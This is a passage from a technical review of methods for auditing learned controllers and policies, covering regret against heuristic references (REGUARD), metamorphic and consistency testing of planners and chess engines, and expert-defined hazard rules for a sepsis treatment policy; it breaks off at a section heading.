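In practice, only the 40 is available. The paper gives no values for ε or δ, and it acknowledges that the theorem doesn't guarantee a successful search. The theorem's coverage also depends on π*, which the paper defines as the best policy in a chosen reference class. If that class contains only the three heuristics, δ is zero, but the theorem covers only regret against those three. If it contains every possible policy, the theorem covers all avoidable loss, but nobody knows δ. An auditor can therefore conclude that the controller loses at least 40 points in some scenario, but can't rule out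 much larger losses.

Chance can produce false alarms here too, because network emulation varies from run to run. Ahmed and colleagues found that this made picking the highest-scoring scenario unreliable. They set aside part of their computing budget to choose among the candidates again after the search, which improved the result by 26% over their baseline.

Pensieve's main reference is a program that receives the actual bandwidths for the next K chunks, tries every possible sequence of bitrates, and keeps the best. With six bitrates available for each chunk, there are 7,776 sequences when K = 5. No video player knows future bandwidths, so part of the measured regret may come from lacking that information.

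### The gaps that REGUARD found

The table shows the average gap between each controller and its reference, and the share of the gap that REGUARD's first set of repair rules removed on scenarios held back for testing.

| Controller | Gap on ordinary traces | Gap in discovered scenarios | Share removed by first rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve (log scale) | 1.09 | 4.84 | 85.0% |
| Sage | 1.66% | 63.84% | 80.0% |
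| Park | 0.29% | 43.49% | 79.1% |

Hè and colleagues summarise the losses as 43–64%, but that range fits only Park and Sage. Pensieve's figures are on a logarithmic scale, so the rise from 1.09 to 4.84 means the gap became about 5,600 times as large.

Randomly chosen conditions already produced an average gap of 40.66% for Sage, so exposing its weakness does not require a clever search. Park's weakness is a single behaviour, overusing one slow server. In the discovered scenarios it sent 76.3% of jobs to that server, compared with 5.6% on ordinary workloads, although at least one fast server was idle at 98% of its decisions.

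Pensieve's enormous gap needs more cautious interpretation. In the most extreme mismatch, it requested the highest bitrate, 4,300 kbps, while the reference chose the lowest, 300 kbps. The link was carrying only 0.001 Mbps, so a four-second chunk would take nearly five hours to download at the highest bitrate and 20 minutes at the lowest. The video was unwatchable either way, but the regret is still huge because the reward subtracts a fixed amount for every second of stalled playback, without limit. With an unlimited penalty, measuring regret doesn't screen out hopeless conditions as it is supposed to, so the auditor also has to set a minimum bandwidth.

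### From a bad scenario to a labelled state

A labelled case needs a state, and the regret of a scenario does not identify one. Equation 11 in the paper marks a state sₜ, visited in scenario e, as risky when

J(π̂*;e) − J(π;e) ≥ τ,

where π̂* is the best heuristic and τ is a threshold. The state doesn't appear anywhere in this condition, so on its own it would mark every state in a bad scenario. The additional condition, that the heuristic also does better from that state, appears only in the accompanying text.

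REGUARD then compares the two controllers' actions and attaches one of three labels. BACK_OFF means the learned controller was too aggressive, as when Pensieve requests more than the link can carry. PUSH_HARDER means it was too cautious. ABSTAIN means the learned controller's action should stand. REGUARD also uses ABSTAIN when the regret is small, when the heuristic isn't reliably better, or when the right correction is unclear, so the label doesn't necessarily mean the controller handled the case well.

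The two-server dispatcher shows how the labels can be wrong. Suppose a scenario leads to state B and, an hour later, to state A. The policy chooses correctly in B and loses 3 minutes in A, so the scenario's regret is 3 minutes. With a threshold of 2 minutes, Equation 11 marks both states. The additional condition doesn't remove the mark from B, because a run that starts in B still reaches A, where the heuristic gains its 3 minutes. The comparison of actions does remove it, because both controllers send that job to the fast server. If they had made different but equally good choices in B, the policy's choice there would have been wrongly labelled as suboptimal.

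Gains and losses can also cancel out. If the policy had beaten the heuristic by 4 minutes elsewhere in the scenario, its regret would have been −1 minute and the mistake in A would have gone unlabelled.

Comparing actions is harder still for Sage. Once Sage and BBR act differently, their queues and sending histories diverge, so they are no longer in the same state. In Park's simulator, the researchers can copy a state and run a heuristic from it. The paper describes no equivalent for Sage, which runs on real network software.

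BBR may also win a scenario without making the right choice at every point. In one scenario, bandwidth fell from 150 to 5 Mbps. Over the next second, BBR's limit on packets in transit averaged about 1,100, and Sage's averaged 19. At 5 Mbps, 1,100 packets take about two and a half seconds to deliver. BBR recovered much faster when capacity returned, but if the link was still slow during that first second, Sage's lower limit may have been the better choice at the time. A label based on BBR's overall win would still treat Sage's limit as too low.

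### Turning the labels into repairs

Wrong labels do less harm in a repair than in a collection of test cases, because REGUARD looks for patterns that recur across many states. It turns these patterns into rules based on what the controller can observe. One rule caps Pensieve at 750 kbps when little video is buffered, recent throughput is in the lowest tenth of its ordinary range, a recent download was unusually slow, and the next chunk is large. For Sage, a matching rule raises or lowers the proposed adjustment by a fixed step. If no rule matches, REGUARD leaves the controller's action unchanged.

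These rules also narrowed the small gaps on ordinary traces, by 19% to 36%. Retraining the controllers on difficult scenarios often widened those gaps, by up to 81% for Park and about fifteenfold for Sage. The rules worked less consistently on scenarios from other search methods. For Park, they removed 68% of the gap on one method's scenarios but only 36% on those from Indago, a program that searches for failures. For Pensieve, they removed 22% of the gap on Indago's scenarios.

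The repair helps answer the doubt about Pensieve's far-sighted reference. The rules use only the inputs available to Pensieve, so whatever loss they removed was avoidable without knowing the future.

Hè and colleagues then searched for bad scenarios again, using the repaired controllers, and learned new rules from the results. After three rounds, the average gap was 3.78% for Sage, 2.43% for Park and 1.24 on Pensieve's log scale. (Park's gap starts at 33.45% in this series rather than 43.49%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) They conclude that the method "fundamentally shrinks the worst-case performance gap". Some real improvement is likely, since the same kind of search had found far larger gaps before. But each figure is a lower bound, which can shrink because the search has missed bad scenarios that remain, so the size of the worst-case improvement is unknown.

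### Learned controllers that were harder to degrade

Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, concluded that hand-built controllers are less robust than learned ones, the opposite of what REGUARD might suggest. They trained an adversary to vary a link's bandwidth between 1 and 96 Mbps so that a congestion controller would use as little of the available capacity as possible. A smoothness limit prevented constant jumps between the extremes. The adversary also had to keep queueing delay at or above its usual level, because a controller can always shorten its queues by using less of the link.

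At worst, capacity use fell by about 12 percentage points for Orca and 7 for Canopy, the two learned controllers. Among the hand-built controllers, it fell by 17 to 19 points for Cubic, Vegas and Illinois, and by 30 for LP. LP is meant for background traffic that gives way to other connections, which explains some of its loss.

These figures compare each controller with its own average on random traces that obey the same limits. REGUARD instead compares each controller with rivals on the same trace. Chen and colleagues also ran every controller on the traces aimed at the others, so their data allow both comparisons. The table shows the percentage of capacity used.

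| Controller | Random traces | Trace aimed at Orca | Trace aimed at Canopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca (learned) | 95.6 | 85.5 | 90.1 |
| Canopy (learned) | 89.7 | 87.7 | 82.7 |
| Cubic | 94.5 | 95.4 | 76.7 |
| Illinois | 98.7 | 95.8 | 83.3 |
| Vegas | 65.2 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| LP | 85.6 | 90.5 | 56.0 |

On the trace aimed at Orca, Cubic and Illinois each used about 10 percentage points more of the capacity than Orca, with shorter queueing delays. Orca's loss was therefore avoidable, and REGUARD's method would count it as regret. Yet Cubic lost more on its own worst trace than Orca did on its worst, so Orca is the more robust of the two in CCLab. A yardstick made from the best of several heuristics hides the weaknesses of each one, because another heuristic usually performs better where it does badly.

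The test conditions differ too. Chen and colleagues did not test Sage, and they varied only bandwidth. Sage's collapse against BBR involved packet loss on the link, which their adversary could not create. Their results can help an operator choose a controller for a link with changing bandwidth, but they don't contradict REGUARD's findings about Sage.

### Rules extracted from existing algorithms

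Earlier work used hand-built controllers to define what a learned one should do, without measuring how well either performed. In *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024) recorded the decisions of two established bitrate algorithms on Pensieve's training traces. They divided the possible inputs into small regions and kept those where neither algorithm ever chose certain bitrates. They then merged similar regions to get 30 rules. One rule allows only the two lowest bitrates when 4 to 5 seconds of video are buffered and the last three downloads were slow.

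The researchers then used a verifier, a program that tries to prove a neural network obeys a rule for every input the rule covers. For a network with Pensieve's original design, the verifier proved 2 of the rules, found counterexamples to 22, and ran out of time on 6. In one case, a larger version of Pensieve requested the highest bitrate when it had only one chunk in reserve and had just had a slow download. One of the older algorithms would have chosen the lowest bitrate.

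On test traces, however, the network with the original design followed the rules in 97% of the decisions they covered. Many of the counterexamples may therefore be inputs that rarely or never arise. One of the two algorithms behind the rules followed them only 87% of the time, so breaking a rule is a reason to examine a state but doesn't confirm that the state is bad. Chaudhary and colleagues describe the rules as guidance rather than strict requirements. The rules also can't reveal a habit that involves no forbidden choice, such as Pensieve's neglect of two of its six bitrates.

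### When every heuristic has the same blind spot

Both uses of hand-built controllers fail if all of them handle a situation badly. The trace aimed at Canopy in the CCLab data is nearly such a case. Canopy used 82.7% of the capacity, and the best hand-built controller used 83.3%. An auditor with only hand-built references would measure a regret of 0.6 percentage points, small enough to be noise, and label no suboptimal behaviour. But Orca used 90.1% on the same trace, with a shorter queueing delay than Canopy, so at least 7.4 points of the loss were avoidable.

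REGUARD's search would also tend to move away from such a trace, because its reward is the measured regret. In Theorem 1, the missing loss becomes part of the reference error, which nobody has measured. The outcome can be worse with rules extracted from older algorithms. If the algorithms share a mistake, the rules permit only that behaviour, so a learned controller that avoids the mistake breaks them.

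Sage is particularly exposed to this problem. Its developers trained it on recordings of hand-built congestion controllers, so it may have learned weaknesses that the controllers it is compared with also have.

Apart from noise, adding references can't lower the measured regret, because REGUARD always uses the best result. The references can also be other learned controllers, as Orca's result shows, or a planner's confirmed plans. Each extra controller requires another run of every scenario during the search, which takes a lot of computing time in emulation. But adding a controller with a different design, such as Orca, is more likely to expose a shared weakness than adding one similar to Cubic.

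## Labels from comparing pairs of related states

Comparing a policy with other controllers does not reveal a weakness that they all share. An auditor can also compare the policy's own performance in two states, one of which is clearly easier than the other. If the policy does worse in the easier state, it must be making a mistake there.

### Checking a relation instead of an answer

This idea comes from software testing, where it is called *metamorphic testing*. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed it in 1998. According to *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026), they wanted to generate more test cases, and the method later became a prominent remedy for the oracle problem. A tester who doesn't know the right output for an input may still know how the right outputs for two inputs are related.

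*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a program that computes factorials. If it returns r for n!, it should return r · (n + 1) for (n + 1)!. A tester who doesn't know the value of 30! can still multiply the program's answer by 31 and compare the product with its answer for 31!. If the two differ, at least one answer is wrong. Matching answers can both be wrong too, since a program that always returns 0 passes this test for every n.

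### Why doing worse in an easier state proves a mistake

For a policy, the relation concerns values. Suppose state t is no harder than state s, so that V*(t) ≥ V*(s), but the policy does worse from t. Then

V^π(t) < V^π(s), as the auditor observed;

V^π(s) ≤ V*(s), because no policy beats the best one;

V*(s) ≤ V*(t), because t is no harder than s.

Together these give V^π(t) < V*(t), so t is a suboptimal state with a value gap of at least V^π(s) − V^π(t). The relation guarantees that a better plan from t exists, so the auditor doesn't need to find it.

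Suppose the two-server dispatcher is in state s, where the fast server has a backlog of 2 minutes and the slow one 6 minutes. The policy picks the fast server, and the job finishes in 3 minutes, including the wait. In state t, the fast server has a backlog of 1 minute and the slow one is idle. The policy picks the slow server, and the job finishes in 4 minutes. Both backlogs are shorter in t, so the best choice there can't take longer than the best choice in s, which takes at most 3 minutes. The policy's choice in t is therefore at least 1 minute slower than the best one. The true gap is 2 minutes, since the fast server would have finished the job in 2.

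### Making a task easier by hand

*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros et al., 2022) is the first study of this method for finding avoidable failures in learned policies. In it, a state t is a *relaxation* of a state s if, for every policy starting in s, some policy starting in t succeeds whenever the first policy does under the same random draws.

They tested policies in three simulated games and wrote the relaxations by hand. In Highway, a car must get through traffic on a two-lane road, and removing a car ahead makes the task easier. This is easy to prove, because driving decisions that avoid a crash when that car is present also avoid one when it is gone. In LunarLander, they lowered the ground to give the craft more time to land. In BipedalWalker, they smoothed the terrain under a walking robot.

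The last two relaxations are plausible but less certain. Repeating the same engine commands above lower ground won't necessarily land the craft, so a proof would need a different policy, which the paper doesn't construct. The walker's environment is deterministic, so the definition only requires that t be solvable if s is.

When the policy fails from a test state, the method makes the state harder, for instance by adding a car, and looks for a version where the policy succeeds. When the policy succeeds, the method can make the state easier and look for a failure. It tries up to 500 versions, each with one small change. Large changes are less useful, because a policy that succeeds in one state will rarely fail in a much easier one.

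Eniser and colleagues compared states in two ways. The first runs the policy once from each state with the same random seed, which takes up to 500 extra runs per test state. The second estimates the probability of failure from 50 runs per state, which takes up to 25,000.

In Highway, where an exact answer was computable, the estimated probabilities found an average of 553 of the 589 bad states in the test pool. The single-seed comparison found 71 of the 80 avoidable failures that occurred under the chosen seeds. The single-seed comparison also found about 59 in LunarLander and 13 in BipedalWalker, where no exact totals were available. A search in LunarLander showed that at least half of all the policy's failures were unavoidable, so labelling every failure as a mistake would have produced many false labels. Each experiment ran for at most 24 hours on a 48-processor machine.

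The proof applies to true failure probabilities, but 50 runs give only an estimate of them. With up to 500 harder versions to try, one may do better by luck alone, as with lookahead in random environments. Eniser and colleagues leave proper confidence bounds to future work, so these labels also need confirming on new runs.

### Deriving relations from the task description

Eisenhut and colleagues removed the need to write relations by hand, for planning tasks with a complete formal description and no randomness. Their program also determines *how much* easier one state is than another. Let c(s) be the cost of the policy's plan from s, and c*(s) the lowest possible cost. A *dominance function* D gives a number that satisfies

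D(s,t) ≤ c*(s) − c*(t).

If D(s,t) is 5, then t is easier than s by at least 5. If it is −2, t may be harder, but by 2 at most. Rearranging, and using c*(s) ≤ c(s), gives

c*(t) ≤ c*(s) − D(s,t) ≤ c(s) − D(s,t).

The policy's plan from t is therefore suboptimal if it costs more than c(s) − D(s,t). In the dispatcher example, both backlogs are at least 1 minute shorter in t, so D(s,t) = 1 and the best result in t is at most 3 − 1 = 2 minutes. The policy took 4, so the comparison now proves the full gap of 2 minutes.

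To compute D, the program splits the task's variables into groups, works out for each group how much harder one local situation can be than another, and adds up the results. It does this once per task, and comparing two states afterwards is quick.

Eisenhut and colleagues built two families of oracles on this function. A *state-morphing oracle* takes a test state t, changes one variable at a time, and keeps up to ten variants for which D gives a usable number. It then runs the policy from each variant, stopping each run as soon as its cost is too high to prove anything about t. These extra runs take a long time when the policy is a slow neural network.

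A *bound-maintenance oracle* instead reuses what earlier runs have shown. For every state it has met, it stores u, the lowest cost that it knows to be achievable. Whenever u(s) falls, it updates related states by the rule

u(t) ← min(u(t), u(s) − D(s,t)).

Suppose the policy's plans cost 20 from s and 30 from t, and D(s,t) = −3. Then u(t) becomes 23, so the gap in t is at least 7. If a search later finds a plan from s that costs 12, s is a bad state too, and u(t) falls to 15. The oracle also passes the improvement back to earlier states on the policy's path. If the policy reached t from another state at a cost of 4, that state has a plan that costs 19.

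The experiments used the neural planning policies and most of the tasks from Steinmetz and colleagues' study. Each oracle had four hours per task, and search-based oracles could spend up to 30 minutes on a state. The table shows the percentage of test states confirmed as bad in six of the nine domains. "Search" applies Aras when the policy reached the goal and an ordinary planner when it did not.

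| Domain | Search | State morphing | Bounds only | Bounds with short search | Bounds and full search | Any oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 84.1 | 11.0 | 32.9 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Satellite | 54.5 | 42.7 | 52.7 | 53.1 | 58.1 | 58.4 |
| Transport | 35.3 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 29.3 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| Storage | 32.6 | 10.8 | 3.8 | 25.5 | 32.6 | 32.6 |
| Matching Blocksworld | 8.8 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 9.6 | 11.6 |
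| Floortile | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 5.0 | 5.2 |

In these domains, adding the relations to a full search raised the final percentage by at most 3.6 points. The main benefit was speed. In Transport, for example, the best search-based oracle needed more than 30 minutes to overtake the bounds combined with a short search. These results date from 2023 and depend on how slow the policies were. Eisenhut and colleagues expect state morphing to do better with faster policies, because it could then try more variants.

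### Relations that are only assumed

Many metamorphic tests rely on unproven relations. Eniser and colleagues cite earlier tests of self-driving systems based on rules such as slowing down by 25% in rain. The rule is sensible as general advice, but a car driving at 20 km/h in a traffic jam has no reason to slow to 15 when it starts to rain, so a policy that stays at 20 breaks the rule without making a mistake.

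For comparison, they tried a rule that a policy should not change its decision when the task gets easier. In Highway, the rule correctly identified only about 40 avoidable failures, compared with 71 for the single-seed comparison. It can also flag a good change of decision, such as moving into the left lane to overtake safely after a car disappears from that lane.

Auditors also commonly assume symmetry. Suppose an auditor assumes that swapping the two servers' backlogs makes no difference to the dispatcher, which would be true only if both servers were equally fast. When the fast server has 10 minutes of backlog and the slow one has none, the best choice is the slow server, which takes 4 minutes. After the swap, the best choice is the fast server, which takes 1 minute. A perfect policy gets both right, but the auditor sees it take 3 minutes longer in the first state and labels that state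 as bad, even though the true gap is zero.

*Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) later applied relations of this kind to five models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. One relation requires the robot to follow nearly the same path whether the instruction is to "pick" or "grab" an apple. The other four concern extra objects, lighting, negated instructions and a moved target. Across 9,320 pairs of tests, the relations exposed problems that checking only for task completion missed. A change of path is a reason to look at the case, but it doesn't prove that either path is bad, because a robot may have two equally good paths to an apple. Whether a pair passes also depends on how large a difference the tester tolerates.

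*Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses relations about plan length, which provide better evidence. In one test, a simulated household robot took 367 steps to reach a toilet, but only 113 when it was given an intermediate goal as well. The shorter route also completes the original task, so it is a better plan that anyone can replay. Under the other relations, an irrelevant action, a stricter goal or a cosmetic change to the room should not shorten the plan. On average, 31.9% of the tests violated a relation. Cosmetic changes need the most care, because a shorter route found after one counts only if it also works in the original room.

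### Consistency checks on superhuman chess programs

Outside small endgames, no human can reliably label the decisions of a program that plays better than any human. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) showed in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that people can still find mistakes by checking relations that even a novice understands. They tested Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), using 400 search simulations per position.

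They used four checks. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling shouldn't change the rating, and neither should swapping the two players' positions. The rating should also stay the same after a player makes the only legal move, and nearly the same after the move that Leela recommends. The table shows how often the ratings differed substantially.

| Check | Positions tested | Difference above 0.25 | Difference above 0.5 |
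|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Players swapped | 400,000 | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The percentages are small, but 0.09% of 200,000 positions is still about 180. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also found inconsistencies in Stockfish, another superhuman chess program.

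A violation shows that at least one of the two ratings is wrong, but not which one. The earlier proof could identify the bad state because V^π(s) is a result that the policy actually achieves, which can't be better than the optimum. A rating is a prediction, so it can be too high. It can also be wrong without leading to a bad move, so an auditor needs more evidence to label a decision as bad. One position from a master-level game provided that evidence. Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning before the move Leela recommended and 0% afterwards, because the move gave White a chance to checkmate.

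In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) questioned how much such inconsistencies matter. They repeated a 2023 study that had found many inconsistencies in Stockfish when it searched only ten half-moves ahead. Inconsistencies were much rarer when they used positions from real games and searched 20 half-moves ahead. They traced many of the differences to the order in which Stockfish considers moves. Reflecting the board changes this order, which affects which continuations Stockfish skips.

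Martin and colleagues conclude that the differences come from how the search works and are not a bug. The evidence for this is good at ten half-moves, where using matching move orders removed about 95% of the differences in random positions and 64% in real ones after a swap of players. At 20 half-moves, matching the move orders removed only 10% and 5% completely, though about half shrank to less than 0.4 of a pawn. The symmetry is a fact about chess, but the assumption that a short search should already give an accurate rating is doubtful.

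*Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao et al., 2025) applied similar checks to six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One check used 500 pairs of positions without pawns, each pair consisting of a position and its 180° rotation. No model rated the two positions within three pawns of each other in more than 10.6% of pairs, and the models often wrongly called the rotated positions illegal. Another check used left–right reflections, but in 349 of 500 pairs the two positions were only approximately equivalent, because castling was possible in the original and not in its reflection. To reduce the resulting error, Hu and colleagues kept only pairs whose two positions Stockfish rated nearly equally.

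### Policies that are bad in both states

A comparison exposes a mistake only if the policy does worse in the easier state. A dispatcher that always picks the slow server takes 10 minutes in state s of the earlier example and 4 minutes in the easier state t, while the best possible times are 3 and 2. It handles both states badly, but the comparison doesn't detect this because the dispatcher does better in the easier state. The detection rate in Highway is probably high partly because the policy is well trained, and such a policy often succeeds in some harder version of a state where it fails.

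A more consistent policy doesn't necessarily make better decisions either. Martin and colleagues note that a patch could make Stockfish's move order symmetric, which would remove the violations caused by the current order, but they expect no meaningful gain in playing strength. In Hu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 was the most consistent model when they left out the rotations, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to Stockfish's ratings.

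The remedy is to use a result that doesn't come from the policy. If a search tries the fast server in state s, it finds that the job takes 3 minutes instead of 10, so s is a bad state. Since t is easier by at least 1 minute, the rule for updating bounds then gives an upper bound of 2 minutes for t. The dispatcher took 4 minutes there, so the search in s also reveals its mistake in t.

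## Labels from experts and from clear-cut situations

Some auditors have no second controller to run, no simulator in which to search for a better plan, and no pair of states they can rank by difficulty. Hospital treatment is an example, because clinicians can't return a patient to an earlier condition and try a different treatment. These auditors rely on experts, who label only situations extreme enough that any competent operator would agree on what to do, or at least on what not to do.

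### What unanimous cases leave out

In the two-server dispatcher, the fast server is the better choice as long as its backlog exceeds the slow server's by less than 3 minutes. Suppose three experienced operators judge this by eye and would switch to the slow server at differences of 2, 3 and 5 minutes. They all agree when the difference is below 2 minutes or above 5, so an auditor who keeps only unanimous cases drops every state in between. A controller that switches at 4.5 minutes makes all its mistakes between 3 and 4.5 minutes, where it loses up to 1.5 minutes per job. Because the auditor has dropped all these states, the controller gets a perfect score on the remaining cases.

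Something similar probably happens in many audits, because people and controllers both find a choice hard when the options are nearly equal. But the losses in contested states aren't always small. The operators disagree because the two servers are about equally good, whereas doctors may disagree because nobody knows which treatment is better. The wrong treatment could then do great harm, and the auditor would still have no label for that state.

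### An obvious choice that Pensieve missed

Clear-cut cases are useful for auditing because learned controllers sometimes get them wrong. Pensieve, a controller that picks the bitrate of streamed video, got some of them wrong. In *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2020) built Metis, a tool that converts a neural network into a decision tree, a readable series of yes-or-no questions. They noticed that Pensieve and its tree both rarely picked two of the six bitrates, 1,200 and 2,850 kbps. Very fast or very slow connections could explain why a controller rarely picked the lowest or highest bitrate, but not why it rarely picked these two. The researchers therefore ran Pensieve on simulated links with constant bandwidth.

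On a 3,000 kbps link, which delivers roughly 2,850 kbps of video, the best bitrate to choose is always 2,850 kbps. Pensieve chose it 0.4% of the time and otherwise switched back and forth between 1,850 and 4,300 kbps. Three hand-built algorithms settled on 2,850 kbps and gave viewers a better experience.

The label is easy to defend because the controller has nothing to predict on a constant link. The hand-built algorithms' results also confirm it, as the references' results do in REGUARD. The problem might not have shown up in average picture quality, because a controller that requests 4,300 kbps for 41% of the video and 1,850 kbps for the rest also averages about 2,850 kbps.

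Meng and colleagues suggest that the training method caused this behaviour. Training reinforces actions that have already produced good rewards, so once Pensieve did reasonably well with four bitrates, it may have stopped choosing the other two. As a repair, they added examples of those two bitrates to the decision tree's training data. On recorded traffic, the new tree improved viewing quality over the original network by only about 1% on average. A controller can therefore be plainly wrong in a clear-cut case without losing much viewing quality in ordinary use, although the repair may have recovered only part of what was lost.

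### Four hazards in sepsis treatment

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they do not agree on the right doses. The AI Clinician, a policy learned from hospital records, recommends doses of both. Its reward depended on whether the patient survived for 90 days.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, audited this policy without deciding which dose was best for any patient. They used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazards, giving too little or too much of each treatment. They wrote each hazard as a rule that combines a patient's state with a dose.

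The table shows the rules and how often human clinicians broke them. Mean arterial pressure (MAP) is the average blood pressure in the arteries. Central venous pressure (CVP) is a rough guide to how much fluid the circulation holds. Both are in millimetres of mercury.

| Hazard | Patient's state | Dangerous choice | Decisions in that state | Clinicians' dangerous choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
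| Too much vasopressor | MAP above 95 | Maximum dose, over 0.65 µg per kg per minute | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Too little fluid | MAP at most 55, CVP at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
| Too much fluid | MAP at least 75, CVP at least 15, over 10 L accumulated | Maximum dose, over 240 mL per hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

Once the rules exist, a program can score a policy without anyone giving a patient the drug. It looks up each patient's recorded state, computes the policy's dose and checks whether the combination breaks a rule. The data came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, and contained 984,269 decisions. At most 16% of these fall in one of the four patient states, so the audit does not assess the doses in at least 84% of decisions.

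Clinicians broke at least one rule in 21,489 decisions, or 2.2% of the total. The AI Clinician did so in 20,079. Its rate was lower for three of the hazards, and this held when Festor and colleagues raised or lowered the blood-pressure thresholds. The difference for giving too little fluid was not statistically significant.

The clinicians' counts in the table add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the paper's total. One decision can break two rules, so the total should be lower than the sum, but such a round difference could also be an addition error.

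### What the records leave out

According to these labels, clinicians left dangerously low blood pressure untreated more than half the time. Some of those decisions were probably mistakes made under stress, but many may have had a good reason that the records don't contain. Festor and colleagues found that clinicians were more likely to leave it untreated when the patient had less organ failure and was not sedated. They suggest that clinicians may have tolerated a low reading in patients who were otherwise fairly well.

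They also tried to exclude patients whose doctors had limited or withdrawn treatment, but acknowledge that some dying patients remained in the data. Other patients needed unusual care. For example, doctors may deliberately raise blood pressure far above normal after certain brain haemorrhages, which counts as a hazard under the vasopressor rule.

These omissions make the clinicians look worse, but not the AI Clinician. A doctor who stops treating a dying patient breaks a rule, while the AI Clinician can recommend full treatment for the same patient without breaking any, even though its advice may be wrong. Its lower count of broken rules is therefore weak evidence that it is safer than the clinicians.

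The labels record which decisions experts consider dangerous, so they don't measure a value gap either. Festor and colleagues did not assess what happened to patients after dangerous or safe choices, because estimating a policy's results from records of other people's decisions is difficult. Nobody has confirmed that a different dose would have helped the patient in a flagged case.

The researchers then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for every decision in the records that broke a rule. The new policy made 18,929 dangerous choices, 12% fewer than the clinicians but only 5.7% fewer than the original AI Clinician. The improvement is modest given that training penalised the same choices that the audit counted, and that the counts come from the training data. The result shows that the penalties moved the policy in the intended direction, but not that the policy became safer against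 hazards the rules omit, such as giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure.

The retrained policy's estimated value was 90, compared with 99.5 for the original. Part of this drop may come from the penalties, which lower the score even if just as many patients survive.

### How bad a choice has to be

The rules for sepsis draw a sharp line between dangerous and acceptable doses. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, draw the line with the action gap. In their simulated tests, an expert accepts action a in state s if

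V*(s) − Q*(s,a) < δ.

The cutoff δ works like the margin on the value gap, except that it represents one expert's tolerance. In the two-server example, an expert with a δ of 0.1 minutes objects to the policy's choices in both A and C, while an expert with a δ of 5 minutes accepts both, even though the two experts would calculate the same completion times.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues use these judgements to find *blind spots*, which arise when a controller trained in simulation can't detect something that matters in the real world. Their example is a driving simulator without emergency vehicles. A controller trained there can't distinguish a road with an ambulance from the same road without one, so it drives on in both. A state in the controller's representation is a blind spot if the controller's action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that state covers. The same controller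 has fewer blind spots when the expert is lenient than when the expert is strict.

Under this definition, one "unacceptable" label is enough to prove a blind spot, but even a hundred "acceptable" labels can't rule one out, because the next situation that looks the same may include an ambulance.

### Combining labels that conflict

Experts can also give feedback by doing the task themselves. The program then labels a state "unacceptable" whenever the controller would have acted differently from the expert. This is often easier for the expert, but it causes false alarms because two different actions can both be good. A lenient expert leads to more false alarms, because they would have accepted more of the actions that the program flags.

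Ramakrishnan and colleagues combined the resulting labels with the Dawid–Skene algorithm, an established method for working with unreliable labels. It starts from the average label in each state and calculates how often blind spots and safe states seem to get a wrong label. It then uses these error rates to re-estimate which states are blind spots, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

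Suppose the algorithm estimates that 10% of states are blind spots, and that blind spots get an "unacceptable" label 60% of the time and safe states 30% of the time. A state with one "unacceptable" label out of three has a 7% chance of being a blind spot, and a state with five out of five has a 78% chance. If the expert judges the controller's actions directly, safe states never get an "unacceptable" label. The researchers build this into the calculation, so one such label proves that a state is a blind spot.

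They tested the method in Catcher, a game in which a paddle moves to catch falling fruit. In the altered version, some of the fruit is dangerous, and the controller can't tell which. The experts were programs with access to the action values, not people. The strict expert accepted only the best action, and the lenient one objected only to the worst 5% of possible mistakes. The table shows F1 scores for states that the feedback covered. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the method finds most of the blind spots and raises few false alarms.

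| How the expert gives feedback | Strict expert | Lenient expert |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the controller's action in random states | 0.996 | 0.825 |
| Shows the best action in random states | 0.997 | 0.837 |
| Plays whole games | 0.487 | 0.209 |
| Plays whole games, then judges the differences | 0.476 | 0.084 |
| Watches the controller play and corrects it | 0.478 | 0.636 |

The choice of states mattered more than the errors in the labels. An expert who plays whole games moves away from dangerous fruit early and never reaches the positions where the controller gets into trouble. Those positions then go unlabelled, and no method of combining labels can make up for that. A lenient expert who corrects the controller lets it approach the fruit before stepping in, and so labels more of the troublesome positions.

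Asking the lenient expert to judge the differences afterwards removed false alarms but lowered the score, because very few "unacceptable" labels remained to learn from. Random states gave the best results, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues consider them unrealistic for human experts, who would find it more natural to give feedback while watching someone perform the task. For an audit with human experts, the results favour letting the controller act and asking the experts to judge what it does.

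### Finding false steps in a search tree

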